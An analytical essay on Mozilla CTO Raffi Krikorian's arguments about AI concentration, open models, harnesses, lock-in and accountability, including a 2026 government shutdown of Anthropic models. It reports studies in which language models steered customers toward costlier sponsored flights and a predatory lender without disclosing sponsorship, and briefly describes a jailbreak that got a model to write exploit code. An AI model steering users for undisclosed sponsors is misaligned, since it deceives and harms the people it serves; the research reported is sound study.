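# Raffi Krikorian on AI, Concentrated Power and Democratic Accountability

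## Who Krikorian is and how his view of AI developed

Raffi Krikorian is a software engineer, writer and podcaster who became chief technology officer of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, in September 2025. He argues that people, companies and governments are coming to depend on artificial intelligence that a handful of firms run on their own terms, and that those who depend on it should own more of it. This argument became his main theme only in 2026. He had spent much of his career building large central systems for other people to rely on, and when he began discussing AI on his podcast in 2023, he mostly asked who should regulate it.

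### Twitter, Uber and the Democratic Party

Krikorian studied at MIT and later spent five years at Twitter, where he was a vice president of engineering, as Marinova reported in *Former Uber Self-Driving Engineering Exec Got a New Role at the DNC* (2017). He was responsible for the platform, meaning the servers and core software on which everything else ran. He held that job until August 2014, according to FAST's speaker biography, *Mr. Raffi Krikorian*. He then led Uber's Advanced Technologies Center in Pittsburgh, where he oversaw what Mozilla describes as the first fleet of self-driving cars to carry passengers. He left in February 2017.

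That June the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, announced him as its first chief technology officer. Hackers had stolen the committee's emails during the 2016 campaign, and WikiLeaks had published them. Krikorian told Giles (2017), in *The Man with a Plan to Upgrade the Democrats*, that after the election he "just felt that the world was broken". He stayed nearly two years. In that time, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Democratic Party's Chief Technology Officer Will Step Down*, he expanded the technology staff from 14 to 40, tested colleagues with fake phishing emails and brought the party's data operations in-house for the first time.

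Some of what he told Giles is consistent with his 2026 writing. He wanted voting machines secured with paper trails and open-source software whose code outsiders could verify. He also wanted formal regulation requiring social platforms to show who pays for political advertising and how much they spend. Other answers fit less well. He said the committee was as much a target as a multinational but lacked a multinational's budget, and it had moved its email and other services to cloud infrastructure run by companies like Microsoft and Google. That is roughly the usual argument for renting technology, and Krikorian was making it as a customer. He also looked forward to using machine learning to sort voters into audiences on a scale that even the biggest companies had not reached.

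After the committee, he became chief technology officer of Emerson Collective, a philanthropic company that Laurene Powell Jobs founded. He started talking about AI to a general audience while he was there.

### From regulation to ownership

In 2023, Krikorian used the first episode of *Technically Optimistic*, the Emerson Collective podcast he hosted, to ask whether AI needed guardrails and whether governments should impose them. He also asked whether engineers should be responsible for what their software does after release, citing crashes of Teslas in self-driving mode. He offered few answers. His guest John Markoff, a former *New York Times* technology reporter, described two laboratories that opened near Stanford in 1962, one to build machines that replace people and the other to build machines that extend them. Krikorian called this the big theme of the series.

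A guest, rather than Krikorian, raised the subject of corporate power. Adrienne LaFrance, executive editor of *The Atlantic*, worried that big companies would build many of these tools and profit from people's attention and data. Krikorian asked her how anyone could resist the pull of a machine that talks.

He also said in that episode that language models "are not thinking" and are just very good at imitating people who do. By 2026 he described the technology differently. Anthropic had given selected organisations, including the Firefox team, early access to a model called Mythos, which found security flaws in Firefox that people had missed for decades. Krikorian told Hendrix (2026), in *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness*, that his reaction was "this is different". His estimate of what the systems can do is therefore part of what changed between the podcast and the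 later essays.

The second season, in 2024, was about data and privacy. In Emerson Collective's *Technically Optimistic Transcript S2 Episode 8*, Krikorian introduced the writer and activist Cory Doctorow as an old friend. They had met in 2000, when both were talking about peer-to-peer technology and the distributed web, so Krikorian's liking for decentralised systems is much older than his interest in AI. In December 2024 Krikorian published *The Real Authoritarianism*, an essay he summarised as being about how technology became "the new authority in our lives" (Krikorian, 2025). Through the spring and summer of 2025 he wrote newsletter posts on topics including the data collected by cars, a fleet of which he had once put on the road, and preserving data, which he treated as a democratic act that requires copies in more than one institution.

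His clearest statement on concentration before he joined Mozilla came that same summer in *The White House AI action plan*, an essay responding to the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration released on 23 July 2025. In his one-line summary, America's AI future "depends on decentralization, not corporate consolidation". He and the administration did not obviously disagree about open models. The plan had a section encouraging them, as the Open Source Initiative noted in *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, and the AI newsletter Interconnects read that as a shift from the Biden administration's executive order, which contained little about them. Krikorian (2026) saw a different approach in Washington a year later. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, published on 31 July 2026, he described a US government that treats AI first of all as a security asset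 to keep from its enemies, while China uses open models to spread its technology through world markets.

He closed the newsletter on 29 August 2025 with a post of lessons for people who build technology. One lesson, to choose augmentation, returned to Markoff's distinction. Mozilla (2025) announced on 29 September that he would be its first chief technology officer across all its organisations. He said in the announcement that critiques of AI were not enough and that the world needed "real, working alternatives". Digital Terminal's *Raffi Krikorian Joins Mozilla as Chief Technology Officer* quotes a LinkedIn post in which he traced his outlook to a grandfather who had started a small radio station in the Philippines as a public good. He also wrote in the post that technology is never neutral and can concentrate power in a few hands.

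Krikorian introduced the slogan on 8 January 2026 in the essay *Owners, not renters* (2026), on Mozilla's blog. He repeated the point at the DLD conference in Munich, telling the audience that "we are renting our intelligence from a handful of companies", as MediaPost's *Are We Building AI's Future on Rented Ground?* reports. He gave the same name to a new newsletter. In essays around an AI summit in India, he applied the idea to countries as well as individuals. In June, the US government suspended access to Mythos, which unnerved governments and companies around the world, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Krikorian's summer essays are largely about who has the power to cut off access to AI.

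His aim also shifted during the year. The January essay was mostly about making open AI as easy to build with as closed AI. In June he told Hendrix that people who work on policy focus too much on models and too little on the "harness", the software around a model. By the end of July, Krikorian summed up the contest as one over "who owns the harness, the memory, and the keys".

### The parts of an AI product

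Krikorian's own assistant, which he described to Hendrix, helps explain these terms. It runs on one of his computers, and when he texts it a photograph of his lunch, it logs the food in his fitness tracker.

An assistant like this generally works as follows. The photograph goes first to the harness. Krikorian uses an open-source one called Hermes. The harness builds a request from the picture, instructions, a list of available tools and its memory, which is the stored information about the user, such as which fitness tracker he has. It then sends the request to the model, which can identify the food in the picture. A model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine the output for a given input. If the model runs in someone else's data centre, the request travels through an API, an interface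 that lets one company's software send work to another's, usually for a fee that depends on the amount of text.

The model returns only text, which might contain an estimate of the meal and a request to enter it in the tracker. The model can't open the tracker, so the harness determines whether to carry out the request. If it does, it returns the result to the model for the next step, and the process repeats until the job is finished. Harnesses increasingly connect to outside tools and information through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic devised and then gave away.

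Permissions are therefore set largely in the harness. Krikorian set his up so that it won't send email on his behalf, without altering the model. He also told Hendrix that a good harness makes the same model some 10 to 20 per cent better at coding tasks. He named no study, so the figure is best taken as an engineer's rough estimate. If it is about right, a small company with little capital can improve a large company's model a fair amount, and a government that regulates only the model will miss much of what determines how the product behaves.

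A person can also own one part and rent another. Krikorian owns the harness and rents the computing, which he said happens in a remote data centre. The whole arrangement costs him about $1,500 a month, a price he called unsustainable. He guessed that running everything on his laptop's graphics chip might cut that to $50, which he still thought too much for most people. Memory raises a different difficulty. Krikorian says leverage belongs to "whoever holds your history", and a user who changes assistants and can't take that history along has to start over.

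Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the model's numbers, called weights, run them on their own hardware and adjust them. Open-source AI, in the stricter sense, also requires the code and enough information about the training data to rebuild the model. Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, for example, but The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* points out that Meta doesn't publish the training data, and that the Llama 4 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which Meta may refuse.

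Krikorian often says "open source" for both kinds. This loose usage doesn't affect one half of his complaint, because nobody can switch off a copy of the weights that a user already has. It matters more for the other half, that people cannot inspect the systems they depend on. Researchers can use downloaded weights to test a model and examine its internals, but the weights don't show what the developer trained it on or why.

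### Mozilla's stake in the argument

Krikorian's public case is also his employer's strategy, and he says so openly. *Owners, not renters*, his January essay, has "Mozilla's open source AI strategy" in its full title, and much of it is a plan of work for 2026. Mozilla.ai, one of the group's companies, is building software components intended to make starting with open AI as simple as a single API call. On a page where Mozilla lists Krikorian as a director, the company says it makes tools "you can own, not rent". The Mozilla Data Collective is building a marketplace for licensed training data, a venture fund invests in open-source AI companies, and the foundation gives grants to researchers and projects. Mozilla will therefore have something to offer developers and governments if they come to share Krikorian's view. The parent organisation has adopted what Mozilla calls a double bottom line,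 measuring progress in both mission and money.

None of this makes him wrong, and he recommended open, checkable code for voting machines eight years before he took the job. But his ties to Mozilla also predate it. He joined the Mozilla Foundation's board in 2023 and Mozilla.ai's in 2024, and Mozilla named him chair of Mozilla.ai while he was still at Emerson Collective. When he wrote about decentralisation in the summer of 2025, he was already helping to govern an organisation that builds open AI tools.

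In the January essay, Krikorian concedes that closed systems are winning because they are easier to use, that the open alternatives are fragmented, and that he has used a closed API himself on late-night projects. These concessions probably deserve extra weight because they cut against Mozilla's interest. His account of Mozilla's history is more flattering. He says Firefox broke Microsoft's hold on the browser market, taking Internet Explorer from 95 per cent to 55 per cent in a few years, and that open AI could do something similar. Firefox did weaken Microsoft's hold, but Google's Chrome then took over most of the market. When Mozilla's browser company appointed a new chief executive in December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025) listed Chrome's dominance among the problems awaiting him.

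Mozilla also has some reason to stay on good terms with the closed laboratories. Firefox is safer because Anthropic chose to give the Firefox team early access to Mythos. Krikorian told Hendrix he was very grateful for that, but argued that the maintainers of other widely used software, including those who maintain a small tool alone, should get the same access.

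## Why he thinks a few companies will hold too much power

Krikorian argues that AI is coming to stand between people and the information they use. The companies that own it, he says, want things their users don't want, and users can't look inside it to check. The software and stored history around the model also make it hard to leave. A few companies therefore gain power over what people see and, as assistants start to act for them, over what they do. Some evidence supports most of these steps, though the figures he most often quotes support him less than he thinks.

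### An intermediary with its own interests

In his January 2026 essay for Mozilla, Krikorian called AI "Layer 8". Engineers traditionally divide a computer network into seven layers, and he meant a new one on top, made up of agents that will negotiate for people and filter what reaches them. A browser is called a "user agent" because it acts for the person using it, and he asked whose interests the new agents would serve. As a sign that the change has begun, he told Hendrix that Google's search traffic had fallen and that more people now leave a results page without clicking anything. He gave no numbers, and he thought AI summaries were only part of the reason.

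His favourite evidence on incentives is a study of shopping advice, which he has credited to different universities. He named Princeton and the University of Washington when he spoke to Hendrix, and again in CXOTalk's *Mozilla CTO*, an interview from June 2026. In Artifacts' *Open it up*, an interview from later that summer, he said he believed it was the University of Maryland. The study is *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 language models from seven families. His first answer was right, as all five researchers worked at Princeton or the University of Washington.

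The researchers had each model act as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. They put a suggestion to favour those airlines in the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model, which customers don't normally see. When a simulated customer asked for a recommendation, the model had two flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent.

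In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in most trials. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times. But when the models mentioned a sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship about 65 per cent of the time on average. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender in 71 per cent of trials.

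Krikorian also told CXOTalk that the systems seem to probe a customer's social and economic status in order to extract as much money as possible, a claim that goes further than the paper. The models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers whose requests hinted at a privileged background, 64 per cent of the time against 49 per cent for disadvantaged customers. But the researchers put those hints in the requests, so the models had no need to probe for them. When the researchers varied both the customer's wealth and the company's commission, the models responded more consistently to the customer's interests than to the commission. This is closer to what one would expect from an assistant that treats an extra hundred dollars as a smaller loss to a rich person.

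A larger limit is that Wu and colleagues told the models to favour sponsors, rather than catching a company doing it. They found that many current models will work against a customer if the business running them asks, even gently. Some businesses now have a motive to ask. OpenAI has started putting advertisements in ChatGPT, and Quartz reported that Google was testing them in its AI search results and that Microsoft's Copilot had carried sponsored content from the beginning. But Krikorian offers no evidence that these companies let advertisers pay to change the answers, as opposed to placing ads beside them.

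### What users can inspect

At the DLD conference in January, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, asked Krikorian whether this was really different from Google. Krikorian replied that Google's ten blue links at least let people see which sources came first and which were advertisements, according to MediaPost. A chatbot usually gives one answer. He told CXOTalk that his mother doesn't really understand PageRank, Google's method of ranking pages, but has some idea of what is going on when she sees the ten links. This transparency is modest, since Google never showed people how it calculated the ranking, but it still seems to matter.

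*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others talked to an assistant that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. People picked a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time when they used search and 61.2 per cent of the time when an assistant tried to persuade them. Most didn't notice the steering. This is probably better evidence for Krikorian's point than the study he cites, because it measured what people chose.

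However, a "Sponsored" label on the products made no significant difference to how often people chose them, so his remedy of letting people see more may not protect users much.

Krikorian told Artifacts that AI will only truly work for him if he can inspect it, run it and understand what it is going to do, and that open source is the fastest way to get there. A reader objected under the interview that a sponsored link almost always comes from the system prompt, the step that fetches information or the program that ranks the options, rather than from the model's weights, and that a company can publish the weights without publishing the rest. Wu and colleagues' results support the reader. The sponsorship in their experiments was a few lines of instruction, and it worked on open-weight models too. Qwen 3 Next, which anyone can download, recommended the expensive flight 70 per cent of the time.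 In the three open-weight families they tested, larger models were worse for the customer than smaller ones.

Krikorian had partly answered this in June, when he told CXOTalk that a model running on his own machine might still contain someone else's biases but wouldn't make a network call to find out which product to promote. That is a good answer for people who run both the model and the software around it, but it doesn't help someone who uses an open-weight model through another company's shopping app.

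There may also be a simpler defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models, adding a request from the user for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. The request cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9 per cent to 1 per cent across ten open models, and from 53 per cent to zero across two OpenAI models. But people have to know to ask, and a table does not solve the problem of harmful products. In all 200 trials involving a harmful product, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a user in financial trouble.

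Some of Krikorian's worries have little to do with whether models are open. He suggested to Hendrix that San Francisco, rather than London, might be the most heavily watched city in the world, counting doorbell cameras, the seven or so cameras on each Tesla, the larger number on each Waymo and the cameras in people's glasses. He offered this as a thought experiment, without an actual count. He was most struck that private companies hold the recordings on their servers. Owning an excellent open model would give a pedestrian no more control over that footage. His answer to this problem is to design systems that can't collect or reveal the data, as with the messaging app Signal, whose operators can't read users' messages and so can't hand them to the police.

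### The cost of leaving

Krikorian compares the harness to the software in a tractor. Farmers bought their machines outright, but the manufacturer kept control of the software, which left them "owners on paper but renters in practice". Krikorian wrote that it took years of lawsuits and then, in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission to start changing that. He thinks the big AI companies are now keeping the same kind of control over the software that will read people's email and book their travel. For the same reason, he doesn't think open weights are enough. A business could download a model, run it inside a closed harness and still be unable to move its work elsewhere.

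Memory also makes it hard for users to leave. Krikorian told Artifacts that a user who switches from ChatGPT to Claude is "talking to an amnesiac". LangChain's *Your harness, your memory*, published in April 2026, makes much the same case, though LangChain sells tools for building harnesses. Krikorian's account mostly leaves out that competition can make switching easier, since a company that wants its rivals' customers has good reason to help them move. In March 2026, according to *Own the memory, not just the model*, Google gave its Gemini assistant a button that imports a user's memory from ChatGPT or Claude. But Google then holds the imported history, so the user still doesn't own it.

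His best figure on lock-in comes from a survey by Zapier, a company that connects business software. He told CXOTalk that about 85 per cent of the businesses surveyed thought they could switch AI providers, but only about 30 per cent managed it when they tried. If that is right, many companies don't find out how dependent they are until they try to switch.

Krikorian also expects AI companies to charge their customers more. He said an engineer at Mozilla.ai was on track to use about $10,000 worth of API calls in a month on a $200 subscription. He thinks the discount is meant to attract customers, and he predicts that it will shrink once the AI companies have gone public, as he says happened at Uber. He concedes that he doesn't know how prices will change. He also suspects that providers alter how their models behave when their servers are busy, but says he has many theories about this and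 nothing to back them up.

### A third of the work and 4 per cent of the money

In July, Krikorian wrote that open models do "about a third of the world's AI work" but collect only about 4 per cent of the money. He attributed the gap to lock-in, saying that a closed harness makes money by being hard to leave and an open one can't make money that way.

Both figures come from the first *State of Open Source AI* report, which Mozilla published that month. The figure of a third is a share of the traffic on one service, OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to many companies' models through a single connection. Krikorian described it correctly to Artifacts. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of the market for running language models. Its traffic doesn't show what people do in ChatGPT's app or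 what they run on their own laptops. The share also changes fast. By July 2026 open-weight models had a majority of OpenRouter's traffic, according to NeuronFeed's summary of a later version of the report.

Krikorian has given two different figures for how much cheaper open models are than closed ones. His website's description of *The State of Open Source AI 2026* says that open models match closed ones "at a sixth of the cost", but he told Artifacts that they are around 50 times cheaper. The first figure is the one to use, because the second compares old prices with new ones. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, explains that the second comes from a fall in the price of running a model about as good as GPT-4, from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (the small pieces of text by which providers charge) in three years. For open and closed models of similar ability today, the report puts the cost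 of closed models at about six times that of open ones.

If nobody were locked in, open models' share of revenue would depend only on their share of tokens and their relative price. Suppose open models handle a third of the tokens, closed models handle the rest, and open models charge a fraction *r* of the closed price. Open models would then earn *r*/(*r* + 2) of the revenue. If they handled only a fifth of the tokens, they would earn *r*/(*r* + 4).

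| Open price as a fraction of closed price | Revenue share with a third of tokens | Revenue share with a fifth of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| One sixth | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| One twelfth | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| One fiftieth | 1.0% | 0.5% |

If a third of the work is sold at a sixth of the price, it brings in 7.7 per cent of the revenue. At a twelfth of the price, it would bring in exactly 4 per cent, which is Krikorian's figure. Price alone could therefore explain the gap between the share of work and the share of revenue.

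Krikorian seems to have paired a newer figure for usage with an older one for revenue. Nagle and Yue found that open models had 20 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025, at about a sixth of the closed price, which works out to 4 per cent of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also takes 20 per cent and 4 per cent from Mozilla's report.

More fundamentally, treating the 4 per cent as a sign that something has gone wrong overlooks price competition. Any company can host an open model, so hosts compete and the price drops towards the cost of the computing. Users keep most of the money that open models don't collect. If open models doubled their share of usage from one third to two thirds at a sixth of the price of closed models, they would still earn only a quarter of the revenue. Something similar has happened at OpenRouter. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter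 growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that its revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent as Chinese open models grew to more than half of its usage in 2026.

Lock-in might still explain why open models don't get more of the work. Nagle and Yue were puzzled that customers kept paying for closed models when a cheaper open one scored better on benchmarks. They estimated that switching would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. They list switching costs as one possible reason, along with trust in familiar brands, wariness of foreign models and lack of information, but say their data can't separate these. OpenRouter makes switching easy, and closed models had 80 per cent of the traffic even there, so technical lock-in was probably not the main reason, although developers may have tuned their prompts to one model and been reluctant to start again. The rapid shift to open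 models on the same service in 2026 also suggests that these customers could leave when they wanted to. The case for lock-in therefore depends on businesses and consumers elsewhere. The Zapier survey of that wider market is suggestive, but good data is scarce.

### The open stack and its limits

Krikorian's remedy is to build an open alternative at each level: developer tools that don't tie a program to one vendor, training data with a known origin and consent, small models that people can inspect and swap, and computing power spread among many owners. As a precedent, he cites Linux, Apache, MySQL and PHP, free programs that developers used together to build much of the web. He doesn't think the alternatives have to win. In Munich, he said that most people don't use Signal, but that it pushed the rest of the industry to take encryption seriously.

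He also wants to keep closed models for the hardest work, such as scientific research. He told CXOTalk that it would be hard for open source to win there because of the money and computing required. He thinks open models are already good enough for everyday jobs like managing a calendar. On planes he writes code with a Qwen model on his laptop, and he uses Claude when Qwen can't solve a problem and he has a connection.

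Mozilla's announcement says the overall gap between open models and the best closed systems "has narrowed to just 3%". Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026) gives 3.3 per cent, up from zero a little earlier. The gap on a single test can be much larger than this average. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on long computer tasks, Carey reports 83.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 67.9 per cent for the best open model. According to NeuronFeed's summary of the later version of Mozilla's report, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and the best closed model, Claude Opus 5, scored 61. Nagle and Yue measured the gap in time, and found in 2025 that open models typically caught up with the best closed ones within three to six months. A delay of that length hardly matters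 for most of the uses Krikorian has in mind.

Ease of use matters more, as Krikorian says. He told CXOTalk that open projects now exist for almost every layer of the stack, but that few are ready for a large business and that putting them together could take an engineer a weekend or a week. Mozilla's survey found that 79 per cent of developers use open models and 51 per cent have put them into production, compared with 63 per cent who have put closed models into production. Krikorian gave Artifacts lower figures, saying that 70 per cent had tried open models and only twenty-something per cent of the total had reached production. The gap between open and closed models persists even at large companies, which can best afford the engineers. Carey reports that 57 per cent of them run open models in production and 73 per cent run closed ones.

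In the meantime he asks developers to adopt four habits. They should build on open harnesses as well as open models, store an assistant's memory in a portable format, keep a second model ready even if they mostly rely on a closed one, and support open models from more than one part of the world. This is sensible advice for a company that already has a working product. But he also tells start-ups to begin with whatever is fastest, which he says is probably a frontier model, and to think about the right mixture later, even though they are likely to become dependent at that early stage. Ordinary users can't do much with the list, and he admits that nobody has yet built them an open assistant that is a pleasure to use.

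Owning the software has risks. Krikorian told CXOTalk that many of the email hacks he saw in politics happened because people ran their own servers instead of using the big platforms' better-protected ones. An open harness also won't give users control if they approve everything an AI agent asks to do. Mozilla found that users approve up to 93 per cent of agents' requests, more or less by default.

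Computing power is still what Krikorian calls the "choke point". Anyone can download Kimi K3, but NeuronFeed reports that it takes at least 64 specialised processors to run. Most people who want a model like that will have to rent it from a company with a data centre. They would be better off than with a closed model, because several companies can offer the same open model and customers can switch between them. But renting falls well short of the ownership in Krikorian's slogan.

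The leading open models also come largely from China. Chinese models account for more than 60 per cent of the traffic among the ten most popular on OpenRouter, according to Carey. Krikorian calls this a concentration risk, and he says the same about the closed providers being American. If Chinese companies stopped releasing new models, users could keep the ones they had but would fall behind. He therefore tells developers not to default to whichever model is cheapest that quarter. Following that advice may mean paying more or accepting a weaker model.

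## What he means by accountability, and whom he would hold to it

Being able to switch models gives users some protection, but it doesn't settle who answers when an AI system harms someone, or who may turn one off. Krikorian has been asking about this since 2023, and he means several things by accountability. He wants people to see how a system reaches its decisions, someone to answer for harm, and the public to have a say. Since June 2026 he has also wanted limits on a government's power to shut a model down. He is vague about most of this, and his only real list of requirements is a single sentence about shutdowns.

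### Explaining the systems

In 2023 Krikorian thought power was moving to the people who build AI. He said in Digiday's *Emerson Collective's Raffi Krikorian explains why he's technically optimistic* that technologists were "holding a lot of the keys" to the shape of society. He told members of Congress that, besides permitting or forbidding things, they should change developers' incentives so that companies put less effort into "the next seductive feature" and more into explaining how their systems make decisions. He wanted everyone to be able to see the inputs and outputs and judge whether they were acceptable.

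He didn't say what the incentive would be, or who would receive the explanation. A traveller needs to know that an airline paid for a recommendation, while an investigator might need the system prompt and a full log. A developer can publish its instructions to a model and record everything the model does, but nobody can yet fully explain why a large model produced a particular answer.

By June 2026 Krikorian was talking about the more practical matter of tracing what AI agents do. He told Hendrix that network equipment makers, which had already built ways to trace traffic across the web, were asking how to do the same for agents. Such records could show what an agent did and on whose behalf, which is probably more useful after something has gone wrong than an explanation of its reasoning, which they wouldn't provide.

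Krikorian doubted that Congress could write the rules itself. He told Digiday that he thought only one member of the House, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, had an advanced degree in AI. He said the best idea he had heard, and one that "might be our only shot", was a separate commission, similar to the Federal Trade Commission, with enough qualified staff to set some guardrails and recommend laws to Congress.

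Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, had already introduced a bill along these lines, the Digital Platform Commission Act. He described it in a 2023 episode of Krikorian's podcast that Emerson Collective transcribed. Bennet wanted an expert agency to regulate the largest digital platforms, with an advisory council that included people from the industry. The agency could also get academics to study the platforms' own data. He argued that Congress would pass one law, perhaps on mental health, and move on, whereas an agency would keep working. His agency would regulate directly, while Krikorian's commission would leave much of the lawmaking to Congress. When Krikorian asked whether regulation should go as far as pausing or shutting down companies' work, Bennet said he didn't know.

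Obernolte disagreed with Bennet in the same episode. If Congress couldn't handle a technical subject, he said, that "should shake everyone's faith in representative government". He knew little about pharmacies, so when a pharmacy bill came up he asked the pharmacists among his colleagues, and he thought Congress could handle AI the same way. He also criticised the European Union for leaving the details of its AI Act to a bureaucracy. His objection has some merit. A commission would know more than Congress, but it would be further from the voters, and Krikorian had complained that technologists already had too much control.

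Without a federal commission, some states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These laws are much more specific than Krikorian's transparency proposals, but they deal with different subjects. A safety framework describes how a company tests for and manages serious dangers, so a customer can't use it to find out why an assistant recommended the expensive flight.

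### Who answers for harm

In the last episode of the 2023 series, Krikorian interviewed James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Manyika sorted the risks of AI into systems that don't work as intended, people who misapply or misuse them, side effects such as lost jobs, and systems too powerful to control. Krikorian asked who was responsible. Manyika said that everybody was, and gave the example of a knife, which can be used to eat or to kill. He described a chain of responsibility running from the developers, through the companies that refine and deploy a system, to its users.

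Krikorian said this reminded him of "guns don't kill people, people kill people". Manyika said that wasn't what he meant. He said a developer has to make the technology as safe as possible, just as a carmaker has to make sure the brakes work, but a driver who steers into a crowded market is a different case.

Krikorian didn't press him further. His challenge was good, since a company that says everyone is responsible can easily end up not paying for any of the harm. Manyika's answer also has some merit, because courts do divide blame between manufacturers and users, but neither man offered a rule for dividing it.

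Krikorian later took the blame himself after his Tesla crashed with his children in the car. They were unharmed, and he had a concussion. In the passage on Readwise, he says he was caught in the "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Parts of a car are built to crumple and protect the people inside, and Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, its human users absorb the blame in a similar way. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, Krikorian (2026) adds that Tesla's driving system requires constant supervision but works so well that people stop paying attention. The data the car records then tends to put legal responsibility on the driver.

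This is his most convincing example, because the same company designed the system that lulls the driver and keeps the evidence that he was lulled. It fits less well with the mixed world he hopes for, where someone might run one organisation's open model inside another's harness and connect both to a third company's tools. He admitted to Hendrix that he doesn't know how responsibility would work there, since someone would have to establish which part caused a given action. He also wondered whether an agent should have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put its user's interests first. He didn't know who would be to blame if a model asked a person to do something improper through HumanAPI, a service that lets models give tasks to people.

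A customer who rents a closed model knows which company to complain to. Someone who builds an assistant from several free projects, most of which disclaim liability in their licences, may have nobody else to blame. Ownership could therefore leave more people in the crumple zone, unless the law places some duties on those who write and distribute the parts.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Krikorian's question to Bennet about shutting things down became practical in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon,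 according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in that time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 security leaders also objected to the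 shutdown, saying that comparable capability was available elsewhere.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department doesn't publish these letters and has often sent them to American chip companies about particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was new.

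The order's legal basis is also in dispute. Lutnick relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions going back to 2009, it had also advised companies that using software remotely isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests the department didn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

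Accounts of Lutnick's reasons differ. News Times (2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, while Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he cited the risk of military intelligence users in China or Russia getting the models. Both are probably right, since he named the kind of danger that the export rule covers but, according to Anthropic, gave no specifics.

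Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the company had refused to patch it. Krikorian wrote that "both cannot be true," but they could both be true if Anthropic heard about the flaw, decided it was trivial and declined to fix it. The public couldn't tell whether the flaw was trivial, which is a better reason for his complaint about secrecy.

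Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. A summary of one of Krikorian's later essays, mehack's *AI Shouldn't Require a Permission Slip*, refers to "one day in June", which makes the episode sound much shorter than it was.

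Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. The company promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

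### Conditions for using the off switch

Within days of the order, Krikorian wrote in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that "The model was never the thing that needed governing. The switch was." That overstates his own view, since he had told Hendrix earlier that month that policymakers shouldn't ignore the model. His list of conditions for shutting down a model is more useful: a government should have a stated threshold for acting, give its reasons in writing, let the decision be contested, and submit it to independent checks.

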